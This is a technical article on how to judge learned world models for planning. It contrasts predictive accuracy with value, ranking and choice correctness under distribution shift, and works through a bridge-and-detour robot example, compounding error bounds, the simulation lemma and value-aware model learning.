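# Judging learned world models: predictive accuracy versus correct consequences under distribution shift

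## Learned world models and two standards for judging them

A learned world model is trained on data, and an agent uses it to predict the consequences of its actions. A robot can use one to compare several ways of picking up a cup before it moves its arm, and a game-playing program can use one to look a few moves ahead. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such models, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality.

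People judge learned world models by two standards. The first is how closely a model's predictions match what happened. The second is whether the model gives correct results for what each of the agent's possible actions would cause, how much that outcome is worth, and which action is best. A model with no errors meets both standards. Real models have errors, so they can do well on one standard and badly on the other, particularly in situations that were rare or missing in the training data.

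### The agent loop and the planner

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with agents that learn from rewards. At each step, the agent acts, the action changes the *state* of the world, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well that step went. The state is a complete description of the situation, including every position and speed. An agent rarely has access to the full state and instead receives observations, such as camera images. In practice, the history of past observations and actions often stands in for the state.

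A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on the later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. The *value* of a state under a policy is the average return the policy produces when starting from that state.

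The environment's *transition model*, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. The agent is not given $P$, so a training algorithm fits an approximation $\hat P$, and often an estimate of the reward, to records of past steps. To predict more than one step ahead, the software feeds each predicted state back into $\hat P$ with the next action, producing a chain of predictions called a *rollout*. Any error in an early step becomes part of the input to later ones.

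A *planner* turns the model into behaviour. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, uses one of the simplest designs, random shooting:

1. Sample a number of candidate action sequences.
2. Roll each one out in the model and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Execute the first action of the best-scoring sequence in the real environment.
4. Observe the new state, discard the rest of the plan and start over.

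Replanning limits the build-up of small errors because each new plan starts from a real observation, but it doesn't correct errors that the model repeats every time.

Other planners use earlier samples to guide their search. In Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, the planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best scores, draws new sequences that resemble those, and repeats. The planner receives a picture of the goal instead of rewards, and a sequence scores well if its predicted end state is close to that goal.

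### What the models predict

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count six kinds of things called "world models", from action-conditioned environment models to engines for synthetic training data. They distinguish a narrow reading, in which a world model predicts the results of actions so that an agent can decide what to do, from a broad one, in which any generator of future states qualifies. The two standards compete only under the narrow reading. Yu and colleagues accept video quality as a good target for a model meant to make videos.

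Four designs are common among models that serve planning.

State predictors work on named quantities. The models in Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), *Not All Errors Matter*, take in twelve numbers that describe a small gridworld, such as the positions of the agent and a key, and predict their values one step later. Aguilar Martín studies a variant in which a language model writes the predictor as program code. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that the quantities can also be symbolic, such as relations between objects instead of coordinates.

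Latent models compress an image into a list of numbers and predict the next list rather than the next image. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several of these models, each predicting further ahead and in less detail than the one below. When a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning.

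Video models predict the frames themselves. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* turns a text or image prompt into a scene that a user can explore and alter in real time. Only selected testers had access when Google announced it in October 2026, according to Gangwar's *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026). A realistic appearance is weak evidence that a scene's geometry is correct. World Labs describes a generated drone shot over a city whose buildings look flawless from above but prove incoherent when someone tries to drive between them.

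Some models do not predict any part of the scene. MuZero, a 2020 system from DeepMind that plays Go, chess and Atari games, predicts rewards, values and promising moves from an internal state that need not resemble the board. Its output cannot be compared with future observations because it does not predict them.

### Predictive accuracy

*Predictive accuracy* measures how closely a model's predictions match observed outcomes, averaged over some set of data. For one-step predictions, the corresponding error is

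$$\text{Err}(\hat M, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\big[\ell(\hat M(s,a),\, s')\big],$$

where $D$ is the data and $\ell$ scores a single prediction. The score might be the squared distance between two positions, or simply 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Training usually aims at a quantity of this kind. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard recipe as maximum likelihood: choose the model that gives the recorded next states the highest probability.

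The score depends on more than the model. $D$ determines how much each situation counts, so a situation that makes up one record in a thousand gets a thousandth of the weight in the average. The loss $\ell$ determines how errors in different variables are weighed against each other. The score can also differ greatly between a single step and a 25-step rollout. For latent models, even the unit of error depends on training, because the error is a distance between vectors produced by the model's own encoder.

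One advantage of predictive accuracy is that measuring it requires little. It is an *open-loop* test: it uses recorded data, so no robot has to move, and nobody has to specify a reward or choose a planner. A *closed-loop* test lets an agent act on the model's predictions and scores what happens. This takes more work, and the score depends on the planner as well as the model. A perfect open-loop score would also be enough by itself. Yu and colleagues point out that a model that is accurate everywhere is sufficient for planning, but that planning does not need such a model and a model of limited size cannot be that accurate.

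When a model's predictions are imperfect, lower one-step error may not mean better performance. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of a latent model called LeWorldModel, compares three trained versions on a navigation task. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals, where success rates ranged from 12% to 54% under one of the two step budgets. This evidence is thin because the versions also differed in how much history they took as input, and three versions are too few to separate the effect of history length from that of one-step error.

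### Consequence-correctness in four grades

*Consequence-correctness* is an umbrella term for standards that judge a model by whether it gives the right outcomes, values, rankings or choices for the actions under consideration. To state these standards exactly, fix a situation $h$ and a set of candidate actions, which may be single actions, sequences or whole policies. Let $Q(a)$ be the agent's expected return from carrying out $a$, and let $\hat Q(a)$ be the model's estimate of that return. The notation $do(a)$ means that the agent sets the action rather than observing it in recorded data.

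1. *Outcomes.* For every candidate, the model gives the right probabilities for everything the reward depends on: $\hat P(\cdot \mid h, do(a)) = P(\cdot \mid h, do(a))$.
2. *Values.* For every candidate, $\hat Q(a) = Q(a)$.
3. *Ranking.* For every pair of candidates, $\hat Q(a) > \hat Q(b)$ exactly when $Q(a) > Q(b)$.
4. *Choice.* The candidate with the highest $\hat Q$ also has the highest $Q$.

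Each grade implies the next. A value is an average over outcomes, so right outcome probabilities give right values if the reward is known. Right values rank the candidates correctly, and a correct ranking puts the right candidate first. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) proves a related result about the summary an agent keeps of its past. A summary with enough information to predict future observations also has enough to determine optimal values, and one with enough for optimal values has enough for optimal actions.

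None of the implications holds in reverse. If a candidate always returns 6 and a model predicts an even chance of 0 or 12, the model has the right value but the wrong outcome distribution. This error doesn't harm an agent that cares only about averages, but a risk-averse agent may reject the candidate even though it is safe. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves more generally that models that agree with the environment on values suffice for optimal planning only if the agent is risk-neutral.

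A model that adds 50 to every value would score a route worth 10 at 60 and a route worth 6 at 56. Both values are badly wrong, but their order is right, so a planner that only compares candidates makes the same choice as it would with a perfect model. Lu and colleagues note that the choice stays the same under any constant shift and any positive rescaling of the scores. Constant shifts are common in practice. In the latent models Lu and colleagues started from, between 35% and 83% of the variance in the scoring error came from a constant shared by all candidates in a given situation.

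The constant is harmless only if it is added equally to every candidate. A model that adds 1 to the reward of each *step* overvalues long plans relative to short ones. If the agent can also stay at home for a hand-coded payoff of 0, the extra 50 makes a trip worth −20 look like a gain of 30.

A model can put the right candidate first even if it ranks all the others in the wrong order, but the rest of the ranking still matters for planners that search in rounds. The planner of Lu and colleagues uses its top 30 candidates to decide where to sample next, so ranking errors below first place can steer the search away from good plans before the final choice.

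Researchers have narrower names for members of this family. *Decision-aware model learning* is the broadest, and Wei and colleagues found 46 papers that belong under it. They credit Lambert and co-authors (2020) with the term *objective mismatch*, which refers to the gap between what a model is trained to do and what the agent needs from it. *Value equivalence*, from *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), belongs with the grade of values. A model is value equivalent if it produces the same value updates as the environment for a stated set of policies and functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this with classical model learning, which ignores how the model will be used and may put effort into modelling irrelevant parts of the environment.

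*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another that is strictly better in the true environment. Being unexploitable is a slightly weaker standard than the ranking grade above, because a useless model that gives every policy the same value meets it by never reversing a pair.

The grades are all-or-nothing, and few trained models meet any of them everywhere. In practice, people report how far a model falls short, using the average error in value, the share of pairs in the right order, or the *regret*, which is the return lost compared with the best available policy.

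### Three sources of distribution shift

Both standards depend on the situations in which they are applied. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the agent uses the model, and it can have three sources.

One source of distribution shift is the planner. The training data come from an earlier policy and contain each state-action pair about as often as that policy produced it. A planner chooses different actions and so reaches different states, even though the world hasn't changed. *World Models* (2018) describes how an agent trained inside a learned model can find a policy that performs well in the model but fails in the real environment, usually because it visits states far from the training data.

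Aguilar Martín built a clear example of this with a cart on a track. There is a small reward to the left and a large one to the right, behind a wall. The model matches the true physics exactly, except that it lacks the wall. Random driving seldom reaches the wall, so the model tends to pass a test on random drives. A planner using the model then drives the cart right in every episode, gets stuck, and loses nearly all the available return. Moving the wall further away, so that fewer random drives reach it, does not reduce the lost return.

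The environment can also change. Parts wear out, a floor gets wet, or rare situations become common. The records then no longer describe the agent's environment, whatever policy it follows.

Lastly, the task can change while the environment stays the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalises this distinction by defining an environment as everything except the reward function and a task as everything except the transition model. A new task doesn't change the accuracy of any prediction, but it can still make a good model a bad one. In the gridworld of Wang and colleagues, one bit of the state is a colour that is irrelevant to the original task. Two models, one with noise on the colour and the other with noise on a different irrelevant bit, both reach the goal 97% of the time. In a second task, the colour determines which of two cells is the goal and which is a hazard. The model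 with noise on the colour drops to 82%, while the other stays at 97%, even though its total prediction error is slightly larger.

### A bridge, a detour and a lamp

A robot that carries loads to a depot illustrates all of this. It can take either of two routes. The detour always works and gives a reward of 6. The bridge holds under light loads, for a reward of 10, and fails under heavy ones, for a reward of −100. The robot knows the weight of its load before it sets out. The depot also has a status lamp, whose colour affects nothing. In the logs, the robot took the bridge on every trip, and 1% of the loads were heavy.

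Model A always predicts that the bridge will hold, and is right about everything else. Model B is right about the bridge and the detour, but gets the colour of the lamp wrong half the time. If a prediction counts as wrong when any part of it is wrong, A errs 1% of the time on the logged trips and B errs 50% of the time, so A is much more accurate by this measure.

Now let each model choose the route. With A, the robot always takes the bridge, and its mean pay is

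$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 8.90.$$

With B, it takes the bridge when the load is light and the detour when the load is heavy:

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 6 = 9.96.$$

B's choices are the best possible, so A's regret is 1.06 per trip, a modest loss that an operator might well accept. Then the depot gets a new customer, and 40% of the loads are heavy. The bridge and both models are unchanged.

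| | 1% heavy loads | 40% heavy loads |
|---|---|---|
| Error of A on bridge trips | 1% | 40% |
| Error of B on bridge trips | 50% | 50% |
| Mean pay with A | 8.90 | −34.00 |
| Mean pay with B | 9.96 | 8.40 |

Measuring accuracy again on fresh data from the new conditions does not correct the ranking. A's error has risen from 1% to 40%, which is a warning sign, but A is still more accurate than B, even though a robot using A loses 34 per trip. B becomes more accurate than A only when more than half the loads are heavy. At about 3.6% heavy loads, a robot using A already earns less than one that always takes the detour and uses no model.

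Fresh data can even make A look better. Suppose the operator records trips while B is choosing the routes. B sends all the heavy loads on the detour, so the bridge carries only light loads. A predicts both cases correctly and makes no errors on these trips. A small test can also make A look better than it is. About 37% of random 100-trip samples from the original logs contain no heavy load ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), and A makes no errors on those samples.

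The error count gives the colour of a lamp the same weight as the collapse of a bridge. If we leave out the lamp, B has no errors, so accuracy picks the right model. Wang and colleagues propose roughly this when they count only *decision-relevant* error. Two of their gridworld models have total errors that differ by 1%, but one has its noise on irrelevant variables and the other has most of it on relevant ones. The first succeeds 97% of the time and the second 37%. This method requires knowing which variables are relevant. The researchers knew this in the gridworld because they had designed it, but they failed when they tried to estimate relevance from data.

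What counts as relevant can also change suddenly. If the depot starts requiring the robot to announce the lamp's colour in advance and charges 20 for each wrong announcement, B will lose an average of 10 per trip to these charges. With 1% heavy loads, B's mean pay falls to −0.04, against 8.90 for A, so A becomes the better model. With 40% heavy loads, B's mean pay is −1.60 and A's is still −34, so B remains better.

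## Prediction error and what it guarantees about plans

In the depot example, a prediction was either right or wrong. Researchers who train world models mostly use graded scores, each of which detects some mistakes and misses others. Besides a low score, planning requires a limit on how much a given amount of prediction error can reduce return. A theorem in reinforcement learning provides such a limit under strict conditions.

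### Scores for a single step

*Log-likelihood* suits models that output probabilities. For each recorded state and action, it takes the probability the model gave to the next state that actually followed, and it averages the logarithms over the log:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in D}\log \hat P(s'\mid s,a)$$

A model that gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 on that step, and one that gave it 0.01 scores −4.6, so the score penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. On a large log, the average falls below zero because the environment is random and because the model's predictions differ from the true probabilities, a difference measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The score does not separate these two effects, so an average of −2 can come from a perfect model of a noisy machine or from a poor model of a predictable one.

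Likelihood can also fail to reflect how far off a prediction is. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives the example of an environment that randomly shifts the state up or down by a fixed amount, and a model that does the same but with a slightly different amount. The KL divergence between the two is infinite, however small the difference. Models that spread their probability in a bell curve around the predicted state avoid this problem.

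*Mean squared error* suits models that output a single predicted state. It averages the squared distance between the predicted and recorded next states over the log. The measure works badly when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose a ball hits a post and lands at −1 or +1 with equal chance. Predicting 0, where the ball never lands, gives a mean squared error of 1, while predicting +1, which is right half the time, gives 2.

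A low squared error may also reflect the system more than the quality of the model. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) included a model that returns zero for every state and action. On a simple linear system, it was about as accurate as a neural network, but it would be useless for control because it predicts the same result for every action.

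Both scores are averages over only the states and actions in the log, so the model's predictions for actions the robot never took in a given situation don't affect either score.

### Scores for latent states, images and video

A common error measure for latent models, given in *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), is the squared distance $\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$ between the predicted vector and the encoder's vector for the next recorded image, averaged over the training data. Because the encoder also produces the targets, the model can reach zero error by mapping every image to the same vector. Designers therefore add a penalty that keeps the vectors spread out.

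Even with the penalty, prediction error is hard to interpret. Halving every number in the vectors cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving any prediction. And if the encoder leaves out a small obstacle, the model can predict the next vector perfectly while the robot drives into the obstacle.

For predicted images, a common score is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR). It compares a predicted frame with the recorded one pixel by pixel and expresses the mean squared error in decibels, so that higher is better. For brightness values from 0 to 255,

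$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

Testers average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) over frames and recorded videos. It weights every pixel equally, which is a problem when the important object is small. For example, a key might cover four pixels of a 64-by-64 grey image and differ from the background by 100 brightness levels. A prediction that omits the key but is otherwise correct scores 38.2 dB. A prediction that includes the key but makes the whole frame 10 levels too bright scores 28.1 dB, which is much worse.

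*Fréchet video distance* (FVD) compares collections of videos. A pretrained network turns every real and every generated video into a vector of features. The tester then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each collection and measures how far apart the two are:

$$\text{FVD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower Fréchet Video Distance is better. The score is usually computed with I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions. I3D can often do this from a single frame. For example, a visible saxophone is enough to identify "playing saxophone". In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the score. They warped one set of videos the same way in every frame, and another set slightly less but differently from frame to frame, which made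 the picture wobble visibly. The wobbling videos scored better, at 310.52 against 317.10.

Features from a different network, VideoMAE-v2, made the score much more sensitive to such wobble. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) attributes this to the feature spaces, because directions related to appearance account for more of the distance than directions related to flicker in I3D's space, but less in VideoMAE-v2's.

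Better features would not fix a more basic problem, which is that the FVD formula does not include actions. If a model generated a good set of driving videos but matched them to the wrong steering commands, its FVD would be the same as if it had matched them correctly. The mismatch would show up in PSNR, which compares each video with what followed the recorded action.

### How small errors compound

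One-step scores start every prediction from a recorded state. In a rollout, only the first step has a true input.

*Multi-step rollout error* tests the model under these conditions. The tester gives the model the first state of a recorded trajectory and the recorded actions, lets it run on its own predictions, and measures the error after each step. Averaging over trajectories gives a curve of error against the number of steps. The actions still come from the log, so the curve is weak evidence about plans that the earlier policy would not have followed. In a random environment, a rollout can also differ from the recording by chance alone. Yu and colleagues point out that such scores can penalise plausible alternative futures.

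The growth of the error depends on how strongly a step stretches differences. Let $f$ be the true step and $\hat f$ the model's step, and suppose the model is never off by more than $\Delta$ when it starts from a true state. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which $\hat f$ can increase the distance between two states, known as its *Lipschitz constant*. If the prediction is already off by $d_{n-1}$, one more step gives

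$$d_n \le \underbrace{|\hat f(\hat s)-\hat f(s)|}_{\text{old error, stretched}} + \underbrace{|\hat f(s)-f(s)|}_{\text{new error}} \le K d_{n-1} + \Delta.$$

Applying this $n$ times gives $d_n \le \Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1})$. With $\Delta = 0.01$, the limits are:

| Stretch factor $K$ | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
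| 1.2 | 0.074 | 1.87 | 455 |

The three models in the table have the same one-step error. Asadi and colleagues prove the same formula for random environments and show that $K$ can be the smaller of the model's stretch factor and the real environment's.

In experiments, too, the growth of prediction error depends heavily on the system being modelled. Lambert and colleagues trained models on linear systems that differed in how quickly disturbances die out. In stable systems, the error soon levelled off, but in most cases only after the predictions had become useless for control. In truly unstable systems, the error grew so fast that they could not plot it. Extra noise raised the error but didn't make it grow faster.

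One response to compounding error is to train the model on rollouts. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) replaces the one-step loss with a weighted average of the errors at several horizons. Another response is to avoid feeding predictions back into the model. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019), Asadi, Kim and colleagues train a model that takes a sequence of actions and outputs the final result directly. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) lists several responses used for video models, including training on partly corrupted past frames and on the model's own samples.

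These methods help, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that none of them eliminates the problem, which is worst in tasks with physical contact, where a tiny difference decides whether a gripper touches an object. Even a lower rollout error may not improve plans. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) argues that training on rollouts from recorded trajectories corrects drift near familiar states but not errors in unfamiliar ones. In its theory, those remaining errors cause planning to fail.

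Errors compound in predicted rewards as well as in predicted states. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) ran a model for autonomous driving through the actions from real trajectories and found that the reward error grew with rollout depth. The model was accurate about ordinary driving, where rewards are near zero, but overestimated how often crashes and similar failures occur. Moderate-length rollouts made learning more efficient, but very long ones made the learned policy worse.

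### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* relates a model's prediction error to the return at stake, which a distance between states does not measure. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced it to prove that an agent can learn to act well in a manageable number of steps. That version requires every transition probability to be close to its true value. Later papers restated it in terms of *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a bridge holds 99% of the time and the model assigns that a probability of 100%, the total variation distance is 0.01.

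Suppose this distance is at most $e$ for every state and action, and the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. Every value then lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $V$ be a policy's true value and $\hat V$ its value under the model.

1. A value is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. The true value satisfies $V(s)=\mathbb{E}_a\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}V(s')\big]$, and $\hat V$ satisfies the same equation with $\hat P$ in place of $P$.

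2. Subtract one equation from the other. The rewards cancel:
$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathbb{E}_{P}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\hat V(s')\big].$$

3. Add and subtract $\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}V(s')$, which splits the bracket into the harm from this step and the harm from later steps:
$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}V-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}V\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big(V-\hat V\big).$$

4. The model misplaces at most a share $e$ of the probability in this step. At worst, it moves that share between a state worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and one worth 0, so the harm is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$.

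5. Let $B$ be the largest value error in any state. The harm from later steps is an average of value errors, so it cannot exceed $B$. Together, $B\le \gamma e/(1-\gamma)+\gamma B$.

6. Solving for $B$ gives
$$B\le\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is squared because one copy is the most that a single wrong transition can change the return, and the other is the effective number of steps at which a wrong transition can happen. If the rewards also have to be learned, their error adds a term with only one such factor, so *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats reward error as less severe than transition error.

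Planners often use $\gamma = 0.99$. With $e = 0.01$, the bound is $0.99\times0.01/0.0001 = 99$, while the largest possible value is 100. The bound therefore rules out almost nothing, even for a model that is 99% right everywhere.

The guarantee for plans is weaker still. The model may undervalue the best policy by up to $B$ and overvalue the policy that the planner picks by up to $B$, so the regret is only guaranteed to be at most $2B$. In the example, this bound is 198, which is larger than any possible regret. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, $e$ would have to be about 0.00005, or one misplaced outcome in 20,000.

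### How far the bound can tighten

Part of the looseness comes from double counting. The derivation adds a fresh 1% of error at every step, even on runs where the model has already gone wrong, so after enough steps the misplaced probability adds up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the share of probability on which model and environment still agree. After $t$ steps it is at least $(1-e)^t$, which is still 37% after 100 steps with $e = 0.01$. With known rewards, their bound is

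$$B\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

In the example, this bound is about 49.7 instead of 99. It can't be tightened under the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In their case, an agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so the true value is 100. The model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of falling into a state with no reward, and estimates the value at 50.3. If the agent could also choose an option with a reward of 0.6 per step, worth 60, a planner using this model would choose it and lose 40 in value.

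*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) infers that further gains must come from changing what the model learns rather than from better analysis of the same error. But extra assumptions about the problem can also tighten the bound.

Planning over fewer steps makes the bound much smaller. Without discounting, the standard bound for a plan of $H$ steps is $e\,H(H-1)/2$. With $e = 0.01$, this is 49.5 out of a possible 100 for 100 steps, but only 0.45 out of a possible 10 for ten steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites compounding error as one reason many practical methods use short rollouts. However, a ten-step plan ignores what happens after step ten unless the agent has some other way to estimate it.

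Smoothness helps in another way. Total variation has the same weakness as likelihood: if a model predicts one exact position and is off by a millimetre, the distance is already 1, the maximum, and the lemma guarantees nothing. Asadi and colleagues measure error by distance instead and obtain

$$B\le\frac{\gamma K_R\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)},$$

where $K_R$ limits how fast the reward can change from one state to a nearby one. They prove this for $K$ below one half, that is, for systems in which differences shrink quickly. With $K = 0.4$, $K_R = 1$, $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value error is at most 1.6. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a bound of the same shape for policies with random actions. Such results suit a damped arm moving through free space. They say little about a bridge that holds at one load and collapses at a slightly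 heavier one, because there the reward jumps.

### Small error everywhere

All these bounds require the error to be small in every state and for every action. A test score is an average over a log, and an average can be small even when some errors are as large as possible. Model A at the depot is wrong on 1% of the logged trips, but it is wrong on every heavy load, so the $e$ in the lemma is 1, not 0.01. The score puts no limit on the error for state-action pairs that never occur in the log.

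Kearns and Singh dealt with this by having the agent collect the data it needed. In each unfamiliar state, their agent tries the action it has tried least often. Once it has tried every action there often enough, the state counts as "known". The planning model contains only known states, and any step out of them ends in a dead end with zero reward. The lemma then holds for this reduced world. The number of visits each state needs grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so the method suits small, discrete problems rather than camera images.

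Some later versions of the lemma do start from an average. Wei and colleagues quote one that combines the model's mean KL divergence on the logged policy's data with a term for how far the new policy departs from the logged one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term exceeds the largest possible value as soon as the new policy takes an action 51% of the time where the logged policy took it 50% of the time, even if the model is perfect on the logged data. A planner that improves on the logged policy will usually depart from it by much more.

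In another respect the lemma demands more than planning needs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives it as an exact equation:

$$Q^\pi-\hat Q^\pi=\gamma\,(I-\gamma\hat P^\pi)^{-1}(P-\hat P)V^\pi$$

The factor $(P-\hat P)V^\pi$ is the model's error in the expected value of the next state. The inverse matrix sums these errors over the states and actions the policy visits in the model, discounting later ones. A prediction error therefore matters only if the policy reaches it in the model and it changes the expected value. Model B predicts the lamp wrongly half the time, so its total variation error is 0.5 everywhere and the bound is useless. But the lamp does not affect any value, so $(P-\hat P)V^\pi$ is zero and B's values are exactly right.

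### The case for accuracy as a standard

The lemma gives a weak guarantee for any single plan, but it applies to many plans at once. The reward drops out in the second step of the derivation, and the policy can be any policy, so a single small $e$ limits the value error for every policy under every reward function between 0 and 1. At $e = 0$ the limit is zero, and the model gives the correct value of every policy under all of these reward functions.

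When the tasks are unknown during training, it is reasonable to count errors in every detail. Someone building a general-purpose robot, for example, can't list in advance which details will affect the reward. Before the depot charged for wrong announcements, model B would have passed a test of values, but its accuracy score already showed that it was wrong about the lamp half the time.

Training for predictive accuracy also makes better use of the available data. It needs no reward, so logs from one task can be used to train a model for another. An episode of 500 steps in a world described by twelve numbers gives 6,000 prediction targets, while a record of whether the episode succeeded gives one. These prediction targets also stay the same when the policy changes. Wei and colleagues note that, from a Bayesian point of view, learning from single transitions is theoretically optimal if the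 agent keeps track of everything it is still unsure about. In practice, tracking all of this uncertainty usually takes too much computation.

However, it is difficult to make a model accurate everywhere. Lambert and colleagues observe that switching to a different model with the same data tends to move errors rather than remove them. Learning a model that is accurate everywhere also takes more data than learning to make good decisions. A world with 1,000 states and 10 actions has about 10 million transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* proves that an agent able to sample any state and action can find a nearly optimal policy from fewer observations than there are transition probabilities, and therefore before it has an accurate model of the world.

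## Judging a model by the values it yields

Prediction errors that change no value do not affect a plan's estimated return, as the exact form of the simulation lemma shows. A training method can therefore aim for correct values instead of predicting everything.

### The Bellman operator

The methods in this family compare a model with the environment through the *Bellman operator*. It takes a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and it returns a new function of the same kind. For each state, it adds the expected reward of the next step to the discounted average of $v$ over the next states:

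$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s'\sim P}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

If the reward is 2, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the next state is equally likely to have a $v$ of 10 or 20, the result is $2+0.9\times15=15.5$.

Repeating the operation makes any starting function converge to the policy's true value function, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and a state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, a starting guess of 0 becomes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches 10.

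A learned model has its own operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses the model's rewards and transitions in the same formula. A planner that computes values this way uses the model only through that operator. If the operator's output is correct, errors in the predicted states don't make the planner's values wrong.

### Weighing errors by their effect on value

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fitting a model by likelihood is overkill because it ignores the structure of the decision problem. Their alternative, *value-aware model learning*, measures the error for a state and action as

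$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,V(s')\Big|,$$

which is the gap between the true and the predicted average value of the next state. At the depot, a bridge that holds is worth 10 and a collapse is worth −100. A model that makes a collapse one percentage point too unlikely has an error of $0.01\times110=1.1$. Mistakes about the lamp's colour add nothing.

The true $V$ is unknown during training, so the 2017 method trains the model to reduce the largest error across all value functions the planner could represent. A good likelihood fit also limits this error, which is at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ times the largest possible value. But this limit is loose, since with values up to 100 and a KL divergence of 0.02, it allows an error of 20.

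A small value error does not limit the KL divergence. Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), gives an extreme case in which the planner can represent only constant value functions, so the value error is zero for every model, however bad its predictions.

Experiments on a small problem supported the idea. Wei and colleagues report that, with a deliberately coarse class of models, the 2017 method produced smaller value errors and higher returns than maximum likelihood. But it's hard to search for the worst value function while also fitting the model. Farahmand's 2018 version avoids the search by using the value functions that a planner actually produces:

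1. Start with a rough value function $V_0$, such as one based on immediate rewards alone.
2. Fit the model so that its average of $V_0$ over the next states matches the recorded data.
3. Use the model for one round of value updates, which gives $V_1$.
4. Collect more data, refit the model to $V_1$, and continue.

Each round requires one correct number per state and action, the average of the current $V_k$, instead of a probability distribution. In a world with 1,000 states, that distribution has 999 free probabilities.

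Farahmand also proves that, for a single round of fitting, the squared value error is at most that of the best model in the class plus a term that shrinks as the number of samples $n$ grows. This term falls almost in proportion to $1/n$ for simple model classes and closer to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for very complex ones. The proof assumes that the value function doesn't depend on the data used to fit the model, an assumption that often fails in practice.

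### Value equivalence and its theorems

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* turns this idea into a definition. Choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

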